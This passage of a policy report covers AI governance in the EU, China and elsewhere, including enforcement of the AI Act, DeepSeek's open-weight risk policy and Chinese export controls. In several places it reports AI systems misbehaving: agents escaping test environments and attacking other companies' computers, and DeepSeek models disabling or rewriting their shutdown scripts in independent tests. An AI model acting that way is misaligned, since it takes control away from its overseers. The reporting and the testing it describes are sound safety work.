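Meta was willing to publish a safety framework of its own, and had updated it only four days before refusing the Code. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (METR, 2025) lists Meta among the 12 companies with a published policy. Meta's updated framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, but it lacked the sections on manipulation and loss of control that the Code would have required.

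Meta did sign the separate European code on labelling AI-generated content, along with OpenAI, Google and about 190 other organisations, according to *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网). Labelling costs little and comes at the end of a product's development. Meta's behaviour is consistent with judging each code by the cost of complying.

Refusing to sign has had fairly minor consequences so far. The law firm UGGC Avocats reported in *AI Act* (2025) that the Commission planned stricter checks on companies that didn't sign. But models that were already on the market in August 2025, including Meta's Llama 4, released that April, have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Omnibus of 2026 also removed one way for the Commission to put pressure on developers, its power under the original Act to give a code "general validity" across the EU.

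Chinese developers also stayed out of the labelling code, and they have not explained why. The Huxiu article gives one lawyer's reading, which is that China may restrict the export of their most advanced model weights if they commit to European rules to win customers, but that holding back means higher compliance costs in Europe and no say in how the rules develop. They have still found European customers. Siemens is building Alibaba's Qwen models into its industrial software, and the Estonian company Floxy cut its costs by about 92% after switching to a DeepSeek model.

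### The first months of enforcement

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. The AI Office used them on 24 August to send its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers before EU regulators, describes the office's approach until then as very cooperative. In the requests, the office assumed that companies had used that time to prepare, and had either signed the Code or found another way to meet the terms of its three chapters.

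The Commission confirmed on 1 September that more than thirty companies had received requests, but would not name them. In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in an interview covered in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* that about ten companies with the most advanced models had received questions about safety, and about twenty had received questions about copyright and training data. The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies.

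Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the copyright questions went to developers that had not published the required summary of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks. A company that ignores a request or gives a misleading answer risks a fine, which can reach 3% of worldwide turnover for a large developer.

The safety questions covered how companies used outside experts to test their models. Virkkunen considers such testing an obligation under the Act. In its May 2026 framework, OpenAI says only that it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts". If the AI Office insists on Virkkunen's reading, OpenAI will have to commit to outside testing.

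On 6 November the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic a second set of questions about the incidents in which their agents had escaped from test environments. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires. But she said the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She also said the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. She wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. A formal investigation is possible, but she did not announce one.

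Both companies she has named had signed the Code, and by early December the Commission had announced no action under the AI Act against Meta for not signing. A signature does not seem to protect a developer from questions when its models attack other companies' computers. So far the office has responded more to incidents and missing documents than to whether a developer signed. If that continues, other developers may conclude that signing gains them little, though a single heavy fine for a company outside the Code would probably change their minds.

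### Products that came late or not at all

Before the AI Office had any powers, several companies had already kept AI products out of Europe. They rarely blamed the AI Act.

| Product | First launch elsewhere | Law at issue | What happened in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's chatbot Bard | March 2023 | Data protection | Arrived in July 2023 |
| Meta AI, an assistant in Meta's apps | September 2023 | Data protection | Arrived in March 2025, at first for text only |
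| Apple Intelligence on iPhones and iPads | October 2024 | Competition | Arrived at the end of March 2025 |
| Meta's multimodal Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 models | September 2024 and April 2025 | Data protection | Licences excluded people and companies based in the EU |
| Apple's live translation through AirPods | September 2025 | Competition | Arrived in December 2025 |

Google postponed Bard's European launch after Ireland's data protection regulator complained that it had not received enough information about the chatbot's effect on privacy. Google added privacy controls and launched Bard in Europe less than four months after its American debut.

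Meta's dispute lasted longer. In June 2024 the same Irish regulator asked Meta to stop its plans to train AI on Europeans' public posts on Facebook and Instagram. A month later Meta told Axios that it would withhold its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, because the European regulatory environment was unpredictable. Its complaint was about how regulators would apply the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, to training data. Meta still planned to release the models in Britain, whose privacy law is nearly identical, so the text of the law can't have been the whole problem. Meta said European regulators were taking longer than others to interpret it.

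Meta resumed training on Europeans' public posts in May 2025. It had already released Llama 4 under a licence that excluded developers based in the EU, although Europeans could still use products that other companies built on the model. Meta gave no reason in the licence, so the AI Act may have been part of the reason by then.

Apple said in June 2024 that it was withholding the feature because the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a competition law for the largest technology platforms, might force it to open its system to competitors in ways that would endanger users' privacy and security. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, argued that if Apple could not offer the feature under a law that protects competition, the feature must restrict competition.

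Apple's launch schedule supports its claim that the DMA caused the delay. The Commission had placed the iPhone and iPad operating systems under the DMA, but not the Mac's. European Mac owners could use Apple Intelligence from October 2024, while iPhone owners had to wait five more months for much the same AI. If the AI Act or the GDPR had been the obstacle, it would have delayed the Mac version too.

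Competition law still affects how companies add AI to existing services. In September 2025 Virkkunen reminded the largest platforms that they must let users change default services, including built-in AI, and that the DMA limits how they combine personal data across services. Her letter, reported in InfoCom's *Στο μικροσκόπιο της Κομισιόν η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη των τεχνολογικών κολοσσών* (2025), gave Meta's assistant in Instagram and Google's AI search summaries as examples.

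A company that withholds a product can use its absence to argue against the law it blames, so its explanation deserves some suspicion. Still, companies released most of the withheld products in Europe within six months. Europe was too valuable a market to abandon over these laws, as Bradford's theory of the Brussels effect predicts.

Europeans have also lost access to AI because of American policy. In June 2026 the Trump administration placed export controls on Anthropic's most advanced models, and Fable 5 briefly went offline worldwide. The Huxiu article reports that the episode pushed European companies towards Chinese open-weight models, which nobody can switch off from abroad once downloaded.

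### Whether AI is costly to split by market

Bradford expects a strict rule to spread only if keeping separate versions for different markets is expensive for a company. The delayed products show that some kinds of separation cost almost nothing. Apple could turn features off by region, and Meta needed only to put a paragraph in a licence. In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) describe keeping a model at a distance from the EU market as one way a company could avoid being covered by the AI Act without breaking it. They found little documented use of such tactics in response to the Act, which was still new in 2025.

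These companies withheld their existing models or changed the products built on them. None is known to have trained a second frontier model to European specifications, so it is unclear what happens when the law sets requirements for the model itself.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) summarises two opposing arguments about whether developers will follow the EU's AI rules elsewhere. Christoph (2026) argues that these rules will spread less than the GDPR did. Companies had to rebuild their data systems for the GDPR and then had no reason to keep weaker ones elsewhere, but a developer can sell the same AI model everywhere and prepare the full European paperwork only for European customers. Iradukunda (2025) argues that signatories will treat the Code as their worldwide standard, because its safety measures apply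 to the model itself and customising a model for each market is too costly.

OpenAI's framework suggests that each is right about different duties. The company's risk tiers and safeguards apply to a model wherever people use it, but some of its reporting duties apply only in the EU.

### The companies that asked for a delay

In July 2025, a month before the duties for general-purpose models began, the heads of more than 40 European companies asked the Commission to "stop the clock" on the AI Act for two years. The companies included Airbus, ASML, Mercedes-Benz and Mistral. The executives wanted the pause to cover both high-risk AI systems and general-purpose models, and complained that European rules were unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex.

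Most of these companies buy AI or build it into other products. Their burden came mainly from the rules on high-risk systems, which weigh more on European companies than on American or Chinese ones because European companies usually make more of their sales in Europe. Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, had more broadly blamed complex regulation for part of Europe's weakness in technology in his 2024 report on the EU's economy. In September 2025 he called for a pause in the high-risk rules until their drawbacks were better understood.

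Mistral asked for a two-year delay, then announced within days that it would sign the Code. It may have decided that if the duties were coming anyway, signing was the easiest way to meet them.

A Commission spokesman ruled out any pause the day after the letter, but four months later the Commission proposed one for the high-risk rules. Its main official reason was that European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that companies would need to comply.

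### What the AI Omnibus changed

The AI Omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, gave the companies roughly half of what they had asked for. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, it delayed most rules on high-risk systems by 16 months, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It delayed the rules for high-risk AI built into products that EU law already regulates, such as machinery, by a year to 2 August 2028. Developers of general-purpose models got no delay.

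Other changes made the Act stricter. From 2 December 2026, it bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent. The AI Office also gained direct authority over AI products built by the same company as the underlying model, and over AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. It now oversees ChatGPT, for example, as well as the OpenAI model behind it. According to Mondaq, the office can inspect a provider's premises and interview people there.

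The fear of losing business that drives a race to the bottom was certainly present. European companies, Draghi and the US government had all pressed for lighter rules, and the Commission changed its mind within months. Because of the delay, a person rejected for a job by faulty software will lack protections until December 2027 that the original Act would have provided from August 2026. Lawmakers could also postpone the deadline again.

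Even so, the Omnibus is poor evidence of a race to the bottom on frontier safety. Lawmakers kept every systemic-risk duty, although companies had asked them to pause those too, and they strengthened the regulator that enforces them. Late standards were also a real problem, since a company cannot easily follow an unwritten standard. Lawmakers retreated on high-risk systems, where the costs fell on thousands of European businesses. The duties for the most capable models fall mostly on a few American and Chinese developers, so there are fewer voters and employers in Europe to object. Colorado also gave way on high-risk systems, under pressure from the same kind of companies.

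Virkkunen has presented competition as a reason to regulate AI. She said in October 2026 that global competition was so fierce that companies might release products they had not tested enough, and that governments now reluctant to regulate AI would soon change their minds. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reports her view that if a company calls its own system very dangerous, it should not put it on the market.

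### Which other countries have adopted similar duties

If other governments copied the EU's duties, developers would gain less by leaving Europe. The study by Schwab and colleagues is the most detailed check so far on whether they have. It covers the EU and 19 countries without a frontier developer of their own, including Brazil, India, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. It excludes the United States and China.

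Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched each jurisdiction's laws, guidance, strategies and bills for provisions aimed at general-purpose AI. They looked for duties to assess large-scale risks, ways of evaluating models or checking claims about them, prohibitions, and duties to report serious incidents. They worked from the original texts, recorded the absence of a provision as a finding, and had outside experts check the results for each jurisdiction.

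They found 101 relevant documents. Sixteen of the 20 jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of the four areas, so governments broadly agree on what to address. But only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Japan had provisions in all four areas, none of them in binding law.

South Korea's rules are the closest to the EU's. Only these two jurisdictions have binding duties in force that require AI providers across the whole economy to assess large-scale risks. They are also the only two that can bring a model under their rules because of its capabilities or by official designation. The other jurisdictions that define general-purpose AI mostly rely on a written description of the technology. Korea's duties apply to "AI business operators", a wide class that includes companies that only use AI as well as those that develop it.

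Bills in Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria would place compulsory duties on providers, but none had passed by the end of July 2026. South Africa withdrew its draft AI policy in April. Many governments have taken on risk assessment themselves. Public authorities bear 46% of the risk-assessment duties in the study, and the United Kingdom accounts for a third of those. British officials may learn a lot by monitoring AI risks, but their monitoring doesn't require developers to do anything.

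The study is probably biased toward the EU, because the researchers based their categories partly on the AI Act. It also cannot show that one government influenced another, since two governments may write similar rules for their own reasons. The sample leaves out the American states, including New York and Illinois, which modeled their laws on California's.

Anton Leicht, a critic whom Schwab and colleagues discuss, thinks countries without frontier developers should stop trying to regulate how others build models and concentrate on how people use them. Most jurisdictions in the study already do roughly that, and none outside the EU has a binding rule that makes developers evaluate their models. These governments may doubt that they could enforce anything against a company in San Francisco or Hangzhou. They may also expect to benefit from European testing without passing a law, which works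 only while developers keep selling their best models in Europe.

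## China: state rules and what developers disclose

Opponents of strict AI rules in the United States often argue that Chinese companies would take the lead while American ones worked to comply. David Sacks, President Trump's former adviser on AI, said the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts" (80,000 Hours, *China's AI runs on American chips*).

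The argument is harder to dismiss when it is about safety and not just market share. Chinese developers are only months behind American ones. Most release their best models with open weights, which nobody can recall, and few publish safety test results. If a law in California or Europe delayed American developers by longer than that, the world's most capable models would come from companies that disclose less about the dangers, and the law would have made people less safe. A safety minimum that binds only the leading team can also reduce safety in the racing model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman.

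This can happen only if Chinese companies face no comparable rules and Western rules delay American companies by more months than they can spare.

### How a company files a chatbot

In *China's Mythos Moment*, a ChinaTalk podcast from July 2026, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment described how filing under China's 2023 Measures works in practice. Before releasing a model, a company runs a long series of tests and submits the results to the Cyberspace Administration. It also gives officials accounts and API access so they can test the model themselves. Companies have not had to hand over the model's weights. The great majority of the work concerns political content and social issues, and as of July the required tests did not cover cyberattacks.

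In 2023, companies held back models for three to six months while regulators wrote the rules and worked through the first applications. Sheehan describes those early approvals as essentially licences and says they have since become more like registration, though they still take employees many hours. Neither he nor the regulator's latest notice gives a figure for how long a filing takes now.

Judging by the number of filings, the wait no longer seems to be a serious barrier. The Cyberspace Administration's notice *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) reports that companies had filed 1,245 generative AI services by 31 October 2026. They had also registered 955 apps or functions with local offices, a simpler route for products that use a model someone else has already filed. 第一财经's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) gives totals of 988 and 598 for the end of June. Companies therefore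 filed 257 new services in four months, or about two a day. At that rate, officials could hardly investigate each service for dangerous abilities, even if the rules required it.

The regulator can add new subjects to the tests without a new law. Sheehan expects it to add cyberattacks first. The regulator has already made the developer MiniMax add safeguards against writing malicious code, as part of a campaign to clean up AI apps.

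Open-weight releases abroad largely escape this system because the Measures apply only to services for the mainland public. Uploading a model's weights to a foreign platform does not by itself trigger them. A developer might therefore spend weeks showing officials that its chatbot handles political questions correctly, then publish the underlying model for anyone to run without the chatbot's filters. Chinese companies treated these releases as research tools and as a way to catch up with American rivals, according to Actualno's *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* (2026), a Bulgarian news report. In July 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot announced its Kimi K3 model, ChinaTalk's hosts were still debating in *Kimi and Xi* whether Beijing had any way to stop a dangerous model before its weights went online.

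### Why so much regulation produces so few published tests

In October 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis reported on 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers had released in recent years. Only 3.6% of them, or about 31, came with published safety test results, according to Actualno. That is about 95 models per company, so many were probably small variants that hardly needed separate tests. But Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* pointed out that the documentation for a leading model, DeepSeek's V3.2, didn't mention any safety evaluations either when the model was released in December 2025.

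South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for 'frontier risks'* (2025) reported, citing a person familiar with the matter, that DeepSeek had evaluated its models for frontier risks and kept the results private. Private testing is better than none, but customers and rival developers can't tell whether a company that publishes no results has tested its models.

Chinese law gives companies little reason to publish. The filing system requires them to satisfy officials, but neither it nor the 2023 Measures requires anything like California's public transparency report. Because the tests mostly concern content, even officials learn little from the results about whether a model could help build a weapon. Chang and Hsiao report in *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny* that Beijing's caution about AI leads companies to keep what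 they know about risks confidential.

State bodies disclose just as little about frontier risks. In July 2025, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, tested 15 models from three companies, including two DeepSeek models. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* notes that the institute's tests have found high risks but that most of its published results don't identify the models.

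The industry ministry began building a wider safety benchmark in July 2026. According to Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, its six headings are content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. Weapons and loss of control are not among them. China also has a counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. But Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, found that it mainly represented the country abroad and did not appear to be set up to test frontier models.

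The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) placed no Chinese company in the top three, but its reviewers thought that compulsory content labels and incident reporting, together with voluntary technical standards, held Chinese companies to a higher baseline than Western ones on some indicators. China heavily regulates what these companies' products tell Chinese users, but has so far only lightly regulated the catastrophic risks that concern California and the EU.

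Independent Chinese testers have begun to fill the gap. In October 2026 Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran 34 evaluations of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash model through the public interface, without money or special access from the company. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that the model was safer than earlier versions in several respects. But when warned that it was about to be shut down, it disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. That figure dropped to 2% when the testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. The model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, so it might behave differently in normal use.

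A month later another group, Concordia AI, found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 12% of tests with the company's filters on and 40% with them off, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). The 40% figure applies to people who download the weights, because the filters run on DeepSeek's servers and don't come with the model.

### What the state is adding

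China's newer documents deal much more directly with loss of control and cyberattacks. Few of them bind anyone yet.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| Filing under the 2023 Measures | In force | Tests, mostly of content, before a public launch |
| Guidelines on AI agents, May 2026 | Guidance | Ability to detect, block and recover from an agent's improper actions |
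| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, September 2026 | Guidance | List of risks and recommended safeguards, with an annex on agents |
| Export controls on advanced AI, October 2026 | Draft | Licences for sending the strongest models' weights and code abroad |
| Registration of those exports, October 2026 | In force until the final controls | Details of each transfer before it happens |
| AI laws and life-cycle safety standards, November 2026 | Announced, no text | Data, computing power, algorithms, key applications |

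The national cybersecurity standards committee published Framework 3.0 on 14 September under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reports that a foreign ministry spokesman described its contents as recommendations.

The committee had already discussed loss of control in its 2024 edition, which raised the possibility that future AI would obtain resources, copy itself and seek power. The 2025 edition added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, a Korean analysis, finds that the 2026 edition goes further by discussing actual models that deceived evaluators and refused to shut down. The 2026 edition also sets out five grades of risk.

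The annex treats AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, somewhat like employees. It recommends that an organisation give each agent its own identity and only the access its job requires, have a person approve risky actions, and cancel the agent's credentials when retiring it. GB/Z 185-2026, a separate national document on agent identity, is also guidance, as its GB/Z prefix indicates.

Framework 3.0 covers much more than Western frontier-safety rules do. It includes threats to the state's ideology, "cognitive warfare" and damage to cultural diversity. It also counts foreign export controls as a safety risk, because they can cut off chip supplies. A company could work hard to follow it without learning whether its model can help make a pathogen. OhmyNews points out that Chinese frameworks tend to turn into national standards, then rules for particular industries and finally company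 practice, so some of this guidance may well bind developers later.

In their May guidelines on agents, the Cyberspace Administration and other bodies tell developers to get better at discovering and stopping improper behaviour. They also give users the final decision on what an agent does. Chinese standards let developers commission outside safety assessments, but officials have not proposed placing independent monitors inside companies, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

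In November an official at China's economic planning agency announced further legislation, along with safety standards that would apply from a system's development to its deployment. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), an automated digest of press reports, names DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba among the companies likely to be covered. Officials have given no dates, and it is not known whether the standards would require developers to test for catastrophic risks.

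China's past behaviour suggests that the government will tighten its rules if its companies do well. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025), the government put economic growth first after ChatGPT appeared, when it believed its developers were behind, and promised new AI laws once DeepSeek had given it confidence. In this respect, competition could lead to stricter rules instead of a race to the bottom. If Chinese companies gained ground because Western rules slowed their rivals, Beijing might feel freer to regulate them.

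### DeepSeek's policy on releasing weights

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of how it will manage large-scale risks. It is a voluntary commitment, and ChinaTechNews calls it the first Chinese frontier policy written specifically for open-weight models. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control.

DeepSeek will approve online services and open-weight releases separately, so it may judge a model safe enough for its website but too dangerous to release openly. For each risk area, the company compares a new model with the strongest open-weight model and with the leading closed models, which people can use only through their developers' services. It then places the model in one of three tiers.

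| Tier | Ability in a given risk area | Condition for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The normal safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, below the leading closed models | Analysis against DeepSeek's red lines, safeguards, and approval by its ethics committee |
| L3 | Equal to or above the leading closed models | No release unless the analysis documents a safety margin below the red lines; committee approval |

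DeepSeek grades each area separately because a model with mediocre overall scores might still be the best in the world at a dangerous task such as breaking into computers. It also tests every candidate for open release without the filters that protect its online service. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, explains that the company distinguishes what a model can do from what it tends to do, since a model that can deceive people may not tend to do so. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, choose another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

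The ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from the management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) reports that it can also invite outside experts. The teams that evaluate safety must be separate from those that manage releases. Even so, most committee members work for the company, which benefits from releases.

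The tiers measure how much a release would add to what people can already download. That makes some sense, because withholding a model protects nobody if a more dangerous one is freely available. But because the tiers are relative, a model's tier can change even when the model does not. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 60 on an invented scale of hacking ability, the best closed model scores 80, and DeepSeek's new model scores 70. DeepSeek's model is L2 and needs the committee's approval. If a rival then releases an open-weight model that scores 75, DeepSeek's model drops to L1.

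A careless competitor could loosen DeepSeek's policy in this way, but DeepSeek could not loosen it through its own L1 releases, because these are by definition weaker than something already available. The red lines might set a fixed limit for the higher tiers, but they rest mainly on expert judgement, and DeepSeek has not attached numbers to them.

The L3 rule may also matter less than it seems, at least for now. Chinese models are roughly half a year behind the leading closed models, so a DeepSeek model would reach L3 only if it were unusually strong in one area or Chinese models caught up. In the near term, the policy is most likely to make a difference at L2.

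DeepSeek will add a statement to the documentation of each future model about the risks it evaluated and why it decided to publish the model. It has not promised to publish its full analyses, so outsiders will still have trouble checking its decisions. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) describes domestic commitments that DeepSeek and 16 other Chinese companies signed in December 2024. They promised to test for severe threats and be open about their models' abilities and limits, but a year later DeepSeek released V3.2 without publishing any safety results. 刘 doubts whether companies will keep rules they set for themselves when safety and profit conflict.

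### Why the policy resembles the EU's Code

DeepSeek's risk areas are almost the same as those in the EU's Code of Practice. The one clear difference is that the Code also covers radiological and nuclear weapons. If the EU caused the similarity, this would be a case of the Brussels effect in which DeepSeek copied the substance of a code it had declined to sign.

Some details support this. DeepSeek uses the AI Act's term "systemic risk" in its policy's title, and it published a summary, the form in which the Code lets companies disclose their frameworks. The Act also binds DeepSeek in Europe whether or not it signs the Code, and the AI Office questioned Chinese developers, among others, in August, so a written policy would be useful to the company. But IT之家 quotes the policy's explanation that people also call these risks "frontier risks", so the wording may reflect general usage more than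 European law. A document written mainly for the AI Office would probably have included nuclear weapons too.

The evidence for domestic influence is firmer. According to ChinaTechNews, the policy refers to the red-line categories in the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0, which Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory developed together. Three months earlier, Framework 3.0 had also made loss of control a mainstream official concern.

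Researchers in China, Europe and the United States read and cite one another, so all these lists may come from the same research. Actualno quotes DeepSeek as saying that it drew its red lines partly from an emerging international discussion.

Recent incidents could explain the timing. Within five months, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, Moonshot's Kimi K3 had got around a British government test environment, and two Chinese groups had published unflattering shutdown tests of DeepSeek's own models. Alibaba and Tencent had also begun releasing models with reduced hacking ability. But such incidents would mainly make a company worry about hacking and loss of control, so they do not explain why DeepSeek included manipulation, which is in the EU's Code and has long worried Chinese officials.

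The company's next steps should help separate these explanations:

- If DeepSeek was mainly thinking of the European market, it should now publish the training summary that the AI Act requires, add nuclear and radiological risks, or sign the Code's safety chapter. Chinese developers with no European customers should have less interest in a similar policy.
- If it was following Chinese guidance, other Chinese companies should adopt the same list whatever their markets, and their policies should change when the standards committee changes its framework.
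- If the common cause is research, the lists should change after new findings, in companies under very different laws.
- If it was reacting to incidents, its attention to safety should fade in a quiet year.

For now, domestic frameworks and recent incidents seem to explain the policy best, because it cites those frameworks and came soon after the incidents. European law may have affected its form. None of this is evidence that DeepSeek would welcome a binding standard from the EU or China.

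### Export controls and the future of open release

China's commerce ministry has proposed the first direct state control over sending advanced models abroad. On 16 October 2026 it published 40 draft additions to the list of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. Twenty-three of the additions concern AI, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

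The controls would cover the weights and core technology of any model that passed one of three thresholds, ChinaTalk (2026) explains in its analysis of the draft:

- training with at least 10^26 computing operations;
- at least 2 trillion parameters, or weights;
- a place in the world's top ten on measures such as performance, usage or safety.

No released Chinese model is thought to have reached the computing threshold, which is almost identical to the 10^26 operations in California's SB 53. The largest used about 2 × 10^25, a fifth of that figure. SB 53's duties therefore probably don't apply to any Chinese developer yet, even on the widest reading of California's powers. American trade groups were right when they complained in 2025 that the law missed DeepSeek. The EU's lower threshold of 10^25 operations can cover the largest Chinese models.

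Parameter count is a more realistic trigger for China than computing power. Chinese developers are short of chips, and many use a design called a mixture of experts, in which only a small part of a very large model is used for any one piece of text. Such a model has many parameters but needs relatively little computing power to train. Four Chinese models had more than 2 trillion parameters by October, including Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max. None of DeepSeek's models did, though its next one might. A company could also deliberately keep a model just under the threshold. The top-ten test is vaguer, because organisations that rank models often disagree and the draft does not name one.

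The proposal would still allow open release, but a developer would need the state's permission to publish the weights of a new top model. It would exempt technology that is already public. The ministry promised simplified procedures, such as automatic licences, for open-source exports, but the state could withdraw them later. Foreigners could keep using the strongest models through Chinese companies' apps and websites without a licence. The licensing requirement would close much of the gap that the filing system leaves open.

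The ministry cited safety as its reason, including the risk that criminals or hostile groups would use the technology against critical infrastructure. It also has a commercial interest, since several of the controls protect chip designs and trade secrets. A licence officer might consider whether a model is dangerous, or only whether it is valuable. Nothing in the draft yet suggests that a red-line analysis like DeepSeek's would count, although a company with a documented safety margin would presumably get a licence more easily.

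One part took effect at once, and since 16 October companies have had to register transfers of the listed technologies before making them, including deals already under way. The registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to open-source releases, according to ChinaTalk. The draft also exempts anything developers publish before the final rules, which gives them a reason to hurry and could mean less testing in the short run.

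The registration rule also weakens any threat by Chinese developers to relocate. They are less free than American ones to leave their regulator's jurisdiction. In December 2025, Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore, and Beijing had the deal reversed. A company that comes under foreign control must now register the transfer of its technology, and under the final rules a similar deal would need a licence.

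Beijing still has strong reasons to keep models open. President Xi Jinping endorsed open source in a speech in July. About 70% of the derivative models on Hugging Face now build on Chinese ones, according to Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. Kendra Schaefer, the firm's head of technology policy research, thinks only a major security incident could change the government's mind.

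### Whether Western rules would hand China the lead

80,000 Hours puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at about six and a half months. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, by late November some reports had the gap growing to as much as nine months, because the United States had tightened access to chips and American developers had made their models harder to copy.

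A unilateral pause of a year would erase a lead of that size if Chinese developers continued at the same speed. Dario Amodei has similarly argued that democracies can slow down by no more than their lead. That lead can also shrink unexpectedly, as Kimi K3 reminded American observers in July.

If American developers slowed down, Chinese developers might slow down too, because part of their speed comes from following American ones. They can train on the outputs of American models (distillation) and skip research directions that others have found don't work. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that without this help China would be 13 to 14 months behind instead of six or seven. If American companies held back new models for six months of safety testing, Chinese companies would also have to wait six more months to learn from those models, so the real gap might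 hardly change. Limits on computing power or on AI-led research would shrink the American lead more, but probably not eliminate it.

The argument depends heavily on this estimate, which is disputed. Several Chinese developers deny that they owe their progress to distillation. Customers also compare only the products they can buy. During a six-month delay, a Chinese model might match anything on sale from an American company, and some customers would switch even if American companies had better models they had not yet released. ChinaTalk accepts that American developers would lose money but doubts that all of it would go to Chinese developers.

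The difference in resources is less disputed. 80,000 Hours reports that the United States has about 16 times China's AI computing power, and that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argued in November 2025 that safety rules cost too little to matter compared with the US computing advantage, which it put at ten to one.

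California's SB 53 need not delay a release. The EU requires real testing, but the leading developers already do much of it, and the delays to products in Europe have mostly had other causes. The foreign-rival argument is therefore weak against the frontier laws now in force. It is stronger against proposals that could delay a release, such as the licensed auditors and shutdown orders that California is considering, and strongest against a long pause.

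In 2023 Chinese regulators delayed public launches by three to six months, about as long as the present American lead, yet DeepSeek still reached the frontier in early 2025. This shows that an industry can recover from a slow start under a demanding regulator. The delay affected launches but not research, so it is weak evidence about the effects of limits on training.

Some people who cite China as a reason to oppose AI rules would accept a rule once the American lead was large enough, and others would never consider it large enough. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the country needed to be, and none had a clear answer. A company that cites China should be able to say how large a lead, or what Chinese rule, would change its position. If it can't, it probably objects to the rule itself.

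## Company safety policies that depend on what rivals do

A few leading developers state in their safety frameworks how their safeguards depend on what other companies do. These clauses are better evidence than a lobbying letter that a company's acceptance of safety rules is conditional, because a company that invokes such a clause has to explain itself to its staff and board.

### OpenAI: lowering a safeguard after a rival goes without it

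OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels. OpenAI promises adequate safeguards before it releases a model with "High" capability, which could significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm. If a model has "Critical" capability, which could create a new kind of threat, it promises safeguards during development.

Version 2, dated 15 April 2025, has a section on "marginal risk", the risk that a company adds to what others have already created. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that kind of risk. It must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done, and then meet three conditions:

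- the change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- OpenAI must publicly acknowledge it;
- OpenAI's safeguards must remain more protective than the rival's, and it must share information to support that claim.

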